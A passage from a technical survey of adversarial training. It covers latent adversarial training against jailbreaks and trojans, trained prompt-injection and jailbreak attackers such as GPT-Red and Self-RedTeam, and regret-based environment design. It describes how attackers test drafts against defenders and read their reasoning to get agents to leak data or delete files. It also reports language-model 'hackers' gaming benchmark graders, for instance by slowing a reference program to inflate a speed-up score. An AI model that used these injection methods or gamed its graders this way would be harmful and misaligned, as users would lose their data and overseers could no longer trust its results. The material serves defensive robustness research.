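| Humanoid sumo, further adversary | 14% | 46% | 51% |
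| Four-legged sumo, ordinary | 44% | 30% | 29% |
| Four-legged sumo, further adversary | 20% | 19% | 20% |

In three of the four games, the learner gained more from the adversary with predictions. This is more encouraging than the HalfCheetah results, but neither opponent is a clean test, because the retraining included games against the ordinary opponent and the further adversary closely resembles the one in the last column. In four-legged sumo, both kinds of retraining made the learner worse against the ordinary opponent.

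Attackers of language models can have partial access to the defender's internal state. GPT-Red, the attacker built by Wallace and colleagues, often receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to its own output tokens in a trial run. These are equivalent to a game player's action probabilities, but the attacker receives them after the defender has responded.

### Latent adversarial training

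In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the learner's activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns those into an output. With $y$ for the correct output, $\mathcal L$ for the loss and $\theta$ for the network's weights, training solves

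$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each example, the adversary looks for the change $\delta_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that increases the loss most. It follows the loss gradient for several steps and shrinks the change whenever it exceeds the limit. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct output despite the change. This adversary has no policy of its own and starts over on every example. It needs more access than the football adversaries had, because calculating the gradient requires the learner's weights.

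Casper and colleagues let the adversary alter the learner's activations in order to protect the learner from inputs that nobody thought to test. They do not expect real attackers to be able to make such changes. Many different inputs may cause a failure through the same internal state, and an adversary that can produce the state directly doesn't have to find any of those inputs. However, some changes produce states that no input could cause, so the learner may train against impossible threats. To limit this, Casper and colleagues keep each altered activation within the range found in the current batch of examples.

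The experiments compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training, which alters the input, and with random changes to the activations. The first test used an image classifier containing trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer. The measure was the area under the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack. On 18 types of attack absent from training, latent training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The figure was also 68% for trojans triggered by an added patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features of an image.

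For a text classifier, latent training's advantage was about 1% on both attacks and trojans. The comparison was less stark because the "input" adversary altered the numerical encodings of words, which are already inside the network. On the language model Llama 2, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on another. Some settings of each method, including the random method, entrenched the trojans. Results also depended heavily on the choice of layer, and there was no principled way to set $\epsilon$.

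In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues gave the adversary a more specific goal. They paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. The adversary alters activations to make the harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the adversary acts at four points in the network and takes 16 gradient steps to find each change. Training lasts 500 steps.

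Sheshadri and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against six kinds of attack. The last column gives results for refusal training combined with adversaries that alter both word encodings and activations in deeper layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request rewritten by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
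| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text, AutoPrompt method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Optimised text, GCG method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

These figures are the shares of attacks that an automated grader counted as successful. The grader produced many false alarms, so the true shares may be lower. The method took nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The Llama 3 comparison can't separate the effect of altering deeper activations from the effect of altering word encodings, because the last column uses both. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that broke the trained model.

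The most direct evidence that internal access helps the learner comes from their tests on Llama 2. They compared the combined method with R2D2, which trains the model against attacks written as actual text. The combined method did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Searching for harmful text is slow because an attacker can't change words in small, continuous steps the way it can change activations.

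Later work has tried to reduce the computation that latent training requires and to broaden its use. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lightweight alternative to updating all of the model's weights. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the model to agree with statements that describe undesirable personality traits, and the model learns to resist. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses no adversary and trains for only 20 steps on random changes to selected layers. This avoids the computation needed to search for harmful changes, but random changes worked less well than adversarial ones in image tests by Casper and colleagues.

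## Attackers that can test their attack on the defender first

Outsiders who attack a commercial language model usually can't read its activations, but they can send it a message, read the reply, and try again. Developers now let automated attackers do the same during training. The attacker tries a draft on the defender, sees the result, and revises the draft before the attempt that counts.

Much of this work is about prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. If the model follows them, it may leak the user's data or delete files. Other attackers write messages meant to get a chatbot to answer harmful requests it should refuse.

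### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. A match goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, and a place for the attack, such as one search result or one file. It also gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to an outside address.
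2. The attacker sees part of the situation, typically the user's latest message and the original text of the search result or file that it may change.
3. The attacker saves a draft and calls a tool, which inserts the draft into the task and runs the defender. The tool can return the defender's trajectory (what it wrote and did), the probabilities it gave to its own tokens, and the verdicts of other language models that act as judges.
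4. The attacker revises and tests the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits a final version.
5. The training program discards the trial runs and checks that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
6. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and runs the defender again. The attacker earns its reward for reaching the goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task.
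7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker observes the trial runs, but the defender doesn't learn from them. The defender therefore trains only on the attack that the attacker judged best.

Repeated tests are useful because the defender runs again on the final attack, and a draft that worked once by luck may fail on that run. In one example, GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time, and the other worked only once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

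Seeing the defender's token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of tests an attacker needs. Suppose one draft makes the defender comply 1% of the time and another 2%. An attacker that only counts successes needs about 1,200 runs of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If the defender's choice depends on a single token, the attacker can see the difference in that token's probability after one run of each. The reduction is smaller when the defender reasons at length first, because no single token then determines the outcome.

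The validity check limits what the attacker can do, whatever information it has. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but can't change how the defender's search tool works. Without this check, an attacker in a simulation might win by altering things no outsider could change, and the defender would then train against impossible attacks. Wallace and colleagues use ordinary programs and language models to reject such attacks, along with any that break the required format or length.

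### The effects of queries and of training

Testing drafts in sequence should work better than making the same number of independent attempts if the attacker learns from its failures. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40%. If each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise its next chance by two percentage points, that figure rises to 78%. With only two attempts, the figures are 9.8% and 11.7%, so the advantage takes several attempts to build up.

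Wallace and colleagues had an attacker, a model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests, try to make a GPT-5-series defender break its instructions. The attacker succeeded more often when it queried the defender in sequence than when it made the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large. Its weights were frozen, so the whole advantage came from what it observed.

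Training an attacker helps beyond letting it query the defender. In a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without queries, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%.

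These results measure the attacker's strength. To measure the effect on the defender, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers and tested them on held-out attacks: a frozen model without queries, a frozen model with queries, and a model trained by self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. It can also make queries, so training the attacker seems to help the defender beyond what queries provide. But the experiment had no trained attacker without queries, so it can't show whether a trained attacker still needs them.

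Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test what the tool should return. Training against an attacker that learns only whether each draft worked might produce an equally robust defender or a much weaker one.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trained a prompt-injection attacker with help from a separate model, which compared attacks and gave graded feedback even when none had succeeded. Removing this feedback lowered the attacker's success rate by 2.5 percentage points against an easy target, but by 11.6 points against GPT-5-nano, which it rarely beat. Removing the reinforcement learning as well increased the drop against GPT-5-nano to 19.2 points. Detailed feedback may therefore matter more as a defender improves and successes become rare. However, the feedback served partly as reward, so these results don't isolate the effect of what the attacker observes.

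### One defender or many

In preliminary runs with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. As in the coin game with a persistent bias, the attacker can use reward alone to learn one attack that works in every match, so it gains little by investigating further.

Trial runs are more useful when there are many defenders, because the weaknesses vary between matches. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that beat each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which they take as evidence that the attacker had learned to study its opponent and tailor the attack to it. They recommend including defenders that are robust to different types of attack, so that no single attack beats all of them.

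In *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker received no trial runs, but its reward depended on several defenders at once. It became stronger against all three test models than an attacker trained with only one defender. Training against several defenders can therefore help even when the attacker can't tell them apart, perhaps because it has to find attacks that work on most of them, which is a different skill from probing one model for its own faults.

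### GPT-5.6

GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red's weights did not adapt to this defender. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 withstood between about half and 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the test.

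In the contest scenarios, where GPT-Red could query the defender, its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack written by the human contestants. The largest gain was against attacks that imitate the defender's private reasoning, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a message to the model rather than in material it looks up. Wallace and colleagues found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. But the 0.05% is an average over attempts. If each attempt independently had this chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

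These are large improvements, but we can't tell how much of them came from the information the attacker had. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red, and many of the test attacks came from GPT-Red itself. The human attacks are a more independent test, but people wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

### Showing or hiding the defender's reasoning

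Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and companies often hide it from users. An attacker that can read the defender's chain of thought may learn why an attack failed. For example, the defender might have noticed instructions planted in a page and rejected them, or it might never have read that part of the page.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker the company built for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which a model can click and type for the user. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond and returns all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can repeat this test several times before committing to an attack.

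OpenAI gives three reasons for this design. The trace gives the attacker more information than a pass or fail result, and repeated tests let it use more computation. Access to reasoning that outsiders can't see also raises the odds that the internal attacker will find an attack before they do. The first reason is especially plausible here because this attacker looks for harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, and a fail result alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

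The third reason also makes sense, because an attack is just text and works the same for an outsider who never saw the reasoning that helped produce it. The attacker found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI trained an updated browser agent against them. But OpenAI published no comparison with an attacker that couldn't see the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning isn't always necessary, since another research group independently discovered the attacks that imitate a defender's reasoning, according to Wallace and colleagues.

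*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one language model plays both attacker and defender, with each role's reasoning hidden from the other. The attacker rewrites a request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies to it. A separate classifier then checks whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker gets no trial runs against the defender and sees nothing of it before making its move.

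Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, that unsafe replies score below zero, and that the attacker minimises the score. A defender that always refuses gets zero, so the value of the game is at least zero. If some request could push the score below that, the attacker would switch to it, and the players would not be at equilibrium. The reply to every request must therefore score at least zero, or average at least zero if the defender randomises. Trial runs would not help an attacker at equilibrium, but they help in practice because real training stops well short of it.

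The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Both training methods also included ordinary examples to preserve the model's conversational ability.

| Set of attacks | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
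| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better on three of the four sets. But these sets are fixed lists of attacks, and the learner did less well against some adaptive attackers. The success rate of PAIR, which refines a message by reading the replies to earlier versions, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. That of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. This may be partly because such an attacker has much more information than the opponent in Self-RedTeam's training.

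Liu and colleagues compared private reasoning with no reasoning, and never let the attacker read the defender's reasoning, so their results don't show whether hiding it helps. Without reasoning, attacks were less varied, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered only 53% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, against 94% for the full method. On Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning made little consistent difference to safety. Even a test that let the attacker read the defender's reasoning would be unusual here, because the two roles share all their weights and the attacker may already have a good idea of how the defender will respond.

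### Reading the defender's replies

An attacker can also gather information within a single conversation. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers that send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same goal. With $r_g$ for the reward of attempt $g$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the group, the update depends on

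$$\hat A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes attempts that did better than their group's average more likely. If all attempts in a group receive the same reward, the update from that group is zero.

Like GPT-Red, these attackers react to what the defender does, but they have no separate trial runs. A clumsy first message stays in the conversation and may make the defender more cautious. The training algorithm scores each message by the reply it produced, so the attacker learns which messages worked.

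An earlier method, SEMA, makes the attacker write all its messages before seeing any replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the two methods, using attackers built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on requests from the AdvBench dataset. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded on held-out AdvBench requests and on requests from a different dataset, HarmBench.

| Defender | AdvBench, reads replies | AdvBench, writes in advance | HarmBench, reads replies | HarmBench, writes in advance |
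|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8% | 93.3% | 82.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 90.8% | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.3% | 96.6% | 86.0% | 75.5% |

The attacker that sees replies did better on HarmBench against every defender, but usually slightly worse on AdvBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker that can't see replies may overfit to strategies that suit its training requests. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in their rewards.

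The results for trained defenders don't show whether letting the attacker read replies affects robustness, because those defenders trained only against attackers that send a single message. On HarmBench, the success rate of attacks against a 7-billion-parameter defender fell from 18.8% to 8.1% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 4.7% after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed. Training the same defender against the five-message attacker would have been the natural next test.

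### Attacks that become too similar

The attackers in the GRPO study ended up using only a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be why their defenders still did poorly against DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style. They tried two methods that keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random, but neither restored a real variety of strategies.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced the collapse with one of the same attacker models and a different defender. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, three runs retained 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's diversity. The attackers' success rate kept rising, so a designer who watched only that rate would have missed the loss of diversity.

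Three studies measured whether it helps to train the defender as well.

| Study and measure of diversity | Defender fixed | Defender also trains |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: effective number of strategies | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Tan and colleagues: diversity score, no penalty for repetition | 0.004 | 0.514 |
| Tan and colleagues: diversity score, with the penalty | 0.156 | 0.588 |
| Tava: share of original diversity after 12 rounds | 0.50 | 0.89 |

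The last row comes from *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), which also looks for the cause of the loss of diversity. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures. A reward for success alone therefore keeps pushing the attacker towards what has already worked. This push is strong under GRPO when successes are rare. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successful attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 in the update and each failed attempt gets about −0.4. Updating the defender delayed the loss of diversity but didn't stop it.

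Liu and colleagues also found that self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks. This result is about training against a changing defender, so it isn't evidence that hidden reasoning makes attacks more diverse. Narrow attackers can still look stronger. With the penalty for repetition in place, the attacker that Tan and colleagues trained against fixed defenders beat one weak model 95.1% of the time, while the attacker from the full loop beat it 85.4% of the time. Against a more robust Llama model, the full-loop attacker did better, winning 6.6% of the time compared with 2.8%.

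### Comparing levels of information

It would be convenient to rank these systems by how much the attacker sees and check whether the defenders' robustness follows the same order.

| Attacker | What it sees before its final move | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Results of trial runs, often with token probabilities | OpenAI models, many of them using tools |
| Atlas attacker | Reasoning and actions from trial runs | A browser agent |
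| GRPO study, several messages | Replies earlier in the conversation | GPT-4.1, frozen |
| GRPO study, one message | The harmful request and a suggested strategy | A chat model with 7 billion parameters |
| Self-RedTeam | The request it has to rewrite | Chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |

But the systems differ in nearly everything else. The GRPO defenders became more robust when the attacker was a larger model, even though it observed the same information. GPT-Red is presumably far larger than either of those attackers, and it mostly attacks agents with tools, where a failure is a harmful action rather than a harmful reply. Any of these differences could explain why a defender is more robust.

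Even scores for the same system can vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues, citing another paper, report that the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model answers 82.8% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, while Liu and colleagues report 96.0%. The figures may come from different versions of the model. *ACEA* (2026), which proposes a shared arena for such contests, notes that the earlier evaluation frameworks it reviews offer no common way to match any attacker with any defender.

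Using the same test doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary's access if the training methods also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues on the same Llama model. Latent training, which gives the adversary full access to the model's internals, blocked nearly all harmful replies. But it also cut the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, while Self-RedTeam's model answered about 95%. Self-RedTeam uses harmless requests in half of its matches and rewards the defender for answering them, so this difference probably has little to do with what the adversary could see.

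The closest thing to a controlled test uses a different kind of defender, the programs that grade AI agents in benchmarks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), one language model, the hacker, tries to get full marks without doing the task. Another, the fixer, changes the grading program to block each successful trick. The researchers ran this loop with a hacker that could read the grading program's code and with one that couldn't, and also tried letting fixers share their changes across tasks. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the finished grader without seeing its code, both with and without hints about known tricks.

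| How the grader was hardened | Attacks with hints | Attacks without hints |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 62% | 76% |
| Hacker can't read the code | 52% | 20% |
| Hacker can read the code | 2% | 0% |
| Hacker can't read the code, fixes shared | 6% | 0% |
| Hacker can read the code, fixes shared | 0% | 0% |

When fixes weren't shared across tasks, giving attackers access to the code during training made a large difference, even though the attackers in the final test had no such access. Zhong and colleagues argue that the fixes carry over because they repair the underlying weakness, regardless of how the attacker found it. Sharing fixes across tasks achieved almost as much, so discoveries from other tasks could largely replace access to the code. Attackers without access stopped finding new attacks after two to five rounds. With access and shared fixes, they were still finding new ones when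 the run ended after 14 rounds.

One trick shows how access helps. The grader computed a submission's speed-up by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. Twice, hackers that could read this formula realised that they could inflate the speed-up by slowing down the reference program. Hackers without access never found the trick in 49 attempts, though it doesn't strictly require seeing the code.

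The table covers a single grading program. The fixers' final version of that program rejected every legitimate solution until the researchers had it relaxed, and relaxing it did not make the attacks work again. On 77 more varied tasks, the full method cut the success rate of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

A language model may not benefit as much as a fixer from a better-informed attacker. A fixer can read a successful attack, work out why it succeeded and patch the code. Training a language model against that attack only makes its bad response less likely, and whether it also resists related attacks depends on how well it generalises.

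## What the adversary's reward measures

These attackers differ in what they observe before they act, but training changes all of them through a reward, and the reward carries information too. An adversary that never sees an outcome still adapts to whatever its reward encodes. Designers have mainly used four kinds of reward:

| Reward | What it encodes | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | Whether the learner failed | Repeating the first thing that works |
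| Graded score | How badly the learner did | Anything that scores well, including the judge's mistakes |
| Regret | How much better the learner could have done | Tasks that are possible but still too hard for the learner |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two attempts did better | Gradual improvement, by the judge's standards |

### Win or loss

The simplest reward is 1 if the learner fails and 0 if it doesn't. Under the simple update rule, a reward of 0 changes nothing, so the adversary learns nothing until it first succeeds. If an untrained adversary succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of containing a success.

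Scoring each loss as −1 doesn't help an adversary that loses every game. Each update pushes it away from whatever it just tried, but these pushes cancel out on average because every attempt earns the same −1. This is the coarsest form of payoff-only feedback, in which a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt. Once an attack works, the reward reinforces it, as it did in Tava's experiments.

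### Graded scores

A graded score distinguishes between failed attacks. Suppose two attacks fail, but a judge gives the defender's replies a 0.02 and a 0.05 probability of being harmful. The training algorithm can make attacks like the second more likely long before any attack works.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained a language-model attacker this way. A classifier estimates the probability that the defender's reply is safe. The defender is rewarded for raising this probability, and the attacker is rewarded for lowering it and gets a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In a sample of past attacks written by people, 10.9% succeeded against a defender trained conventionally on a fixed set of prompts. Training against the attacker without the bonus lowered this to 9.3%, and adding the bonus lowered it to 4.5%. Zheng and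 colleagues also show that, in theory, an attacker with no incentive for variety ends up using only the prompt with the lowest expected safety score.

The attacker can also improve its score by finding the judge's mistakes instead of the defender's. If it tries 1,000 equally harmless attacks and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best attack will score about 0.32 above the average by luck. Repeating an attack averages out random errors but not consistent ones. If the judge tends to rate dramatic wording as dangerous, the attacker will learn to elicit dramatic wording and the defender will learn to avoid it, which makes the defender no safer. A pass/fail judge also makes mistakes, but a graded score helps the attacker find them, just as it helps the attacker find real weaknesses.

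### PAIRED

Both rewards also give the adversary credit for failures that no learner could have avoided. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a reward that avoids this problem. In unsupervised environment design, the designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values. Each set of values is called a level.

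Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which plays the same levels as the learner and is on the adversary's side. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The learner and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The training program estimates the learner's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and antagonist to increase the regret, and the learner to reduce it. In some runs, the learner and antagonist trained on their own scores instead.

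This is a different regret from those of online learning. It compares the learner with the best possible play on one level, which the antagonist stands in for. With $\theta$ for the level and $U_\theta$ for an agent's expected score on it,

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\text{antagonist}) - U_\theta(\text{learner}).$$

Three levels show how this differs from a purely hostile reward, which is the negative of the learner's score.

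| Level | Antagonist's score | Learner's score | Regret | Hostile reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

An adversary rewarded for the learner's regret does best by building the learnable level, while a hostile adversary prefers the impossible level, where the learner scores 0 whatever it does and so has nothing to learn.

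Regret can be highest on the easiest level that the learner fails. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal in $M$ steps, with a limit of $T$, scored $1 - 0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, a maze that the learner fails has a regret of 0.91 if the antagonist solves it in 25 steps, but only 0.28 if the antagonist takes 200. As the learner masters the short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones to keep earning a reward.

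The adversary never observes the learner. Its input is the partly built maze, the number of the current building step and some random numbers, so the reward is its only source of information about the learner's ability.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the adversary and antagonist respond to the learner as well as they jointly can, and the game reaches equilibrium, the learner's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Minimizing worst-case regret differs from minimizing worst-case loss. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The first policy has the better worst-case score, but its regret on the first level is 100, while the second policy's regret never exceeds 1.

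Minimising worst-case regret provably produces a learner that succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that a single policy can do so and the scores meet one condition. Scores among successes, and among failures, must vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The maze scores don't meet this condition, because successes can earn anything from 0.1 to 1, a range of 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure, which earns 0, is only 0.1.

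The experiments compared PAIRED with a hostile adversary and with domain randomisation, which places the walls at random. After training, the learners attempted mazes that people had designed and that none of them had seen. The two hardest gave these results:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Hostile adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

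Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained learners, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the hostile adversary had the same controls over the maze and differed only in its reward.

In a second experiment, adversaries twisted the joints of the one-legged hopper. The researchers limited the adversaries' strength for the first 300 rounds of training. When they removed the limit, the hostile adversary drove the learner's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible, and its learner coped better with changes in mass and friction.

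### Estimating regret

Regret can fail in the same way as a win-or-loss reward. In one version of the maze experiment, the adversary went through the grid square by square and could put a wall on each one. The longest paths that its learners solved averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 when the number of walls was limited. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary with this much freedom built mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would have scored zero on those mazes, so the regret would have been zero and the adversary couldn't have improved.

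*TRACED* (2025) notes that true regret depends on the best possible policy for each level, which is unknown in complex environments. The antagonist is an imperfect substitute for that policy. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. And if the antagonist and adversary don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues guarantee only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist, which may be a low standard.

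Many later methods have neither an antagonist nor a trained adversary. They generate levels at random, estimate the learner's regret on each, and train the learner repeatedly on the levels with the highest estimates. Two estimates are common. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the learner did better than its own value estimate predicted, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the learner's value estimate from its best score so far on the level. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that both can miss the hardest levels, where the learner seldom beats its value estimate and may never have scored well.

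*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of many methods to such estimates and proposes learnability instead. If the learner solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$. This is zero for levels the learner always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. It is also the variance of the learner's win-or-loss result, so it favours levels where the result is hardest to predict. PAIRED's regret estimate partly measures the same thing. If the antagonist is exactly as good as the learner and gets two tries at a win-or-loss level, the expected difference between its best result and the learner's average is $1-(1-p)^2-p$, which equals $p(1-p)$.

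In a simulated navigation task, training on levels with high learnability produced the best results on the hardest levels. The only method that matched it was an idealised one that chose solvable levels by the learner's failure rate, $1-p$. When that method could also draw unsolvable levels, it chose those and did poorly. A hostile reward such as the failure rate therefore works well as long as every level is solvable.

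An adversary that maximises regret can get stuck on levels where the learner can no longer improve, even if it measures regret exactly. Suppose two mazes look identical to the learner, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A policy made for one maze always succeeds there, while the learner can do no better than guess, so its regret can't fall below 0.5 on both at once. The adversary will keep returning to these mazes and ignore another where the learner's regret is 0.3 and could fall to zero. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning does stagnate this way, and developed ReMiDi, an algorithm that keeps improving the learner on other levels.

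Mead and colleagues worked on both the estimate and the adversary. Their estimate is based on opportunities that the learner missed. Suppose the learner predicts a score of 0.5 at the start of a level, reaches a point where it predicts 0.9, then turns the wrong way and predicts 0.2. A better policy could have reached the same point and continued correctly, so the regret is at least 0.4. This holds only if the learner's predictions are accurate and the level contains no randomness. Because the learner may predict too high a score on an impossible level, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level it has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that the learner hasn't solved yet.

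DEGen's adversary builds each part of a maze only when the learner is about to see it, and receives a separate reward for each part. An adversary that builds the whole maze first gets only one reward, at the end, which doesn't show which walls mattered. On ordinary mazes, DEGen did much better than such an adversary and about as well as methods that replay random levels. It did best when the learner had to find a key and unlock a door, and its advantage was larger in bigger mazes. Training took about four times as long as with replay. The new estimate also improved the replay methods. But DEGen's adversary also observes where the learner goes and reacts to it, which may explain part of its advantage over the adversary that builds the whole maze first.

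Learnability did poorly in the mazes with keys, perhaps because it depends only on whether the learner succeeded, not on how it played. Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, while *DiscoGen* (2026) lists regret, positive value loss and learnability as possible objectives for the adversary. In safety research, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses adversaries that select levels with high estimated regret to keep a learner from learning a goal that only happens to match the intended one in training.

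### AdvGame

An attacker that is rewarded whenever a language model replies badly can earn its reward by making the model produce gibberish, much as an adversary can exploit its reward by building impossible mazes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, a method that gives the attacker and the defending model goals that conflict but aren't exact opposites.

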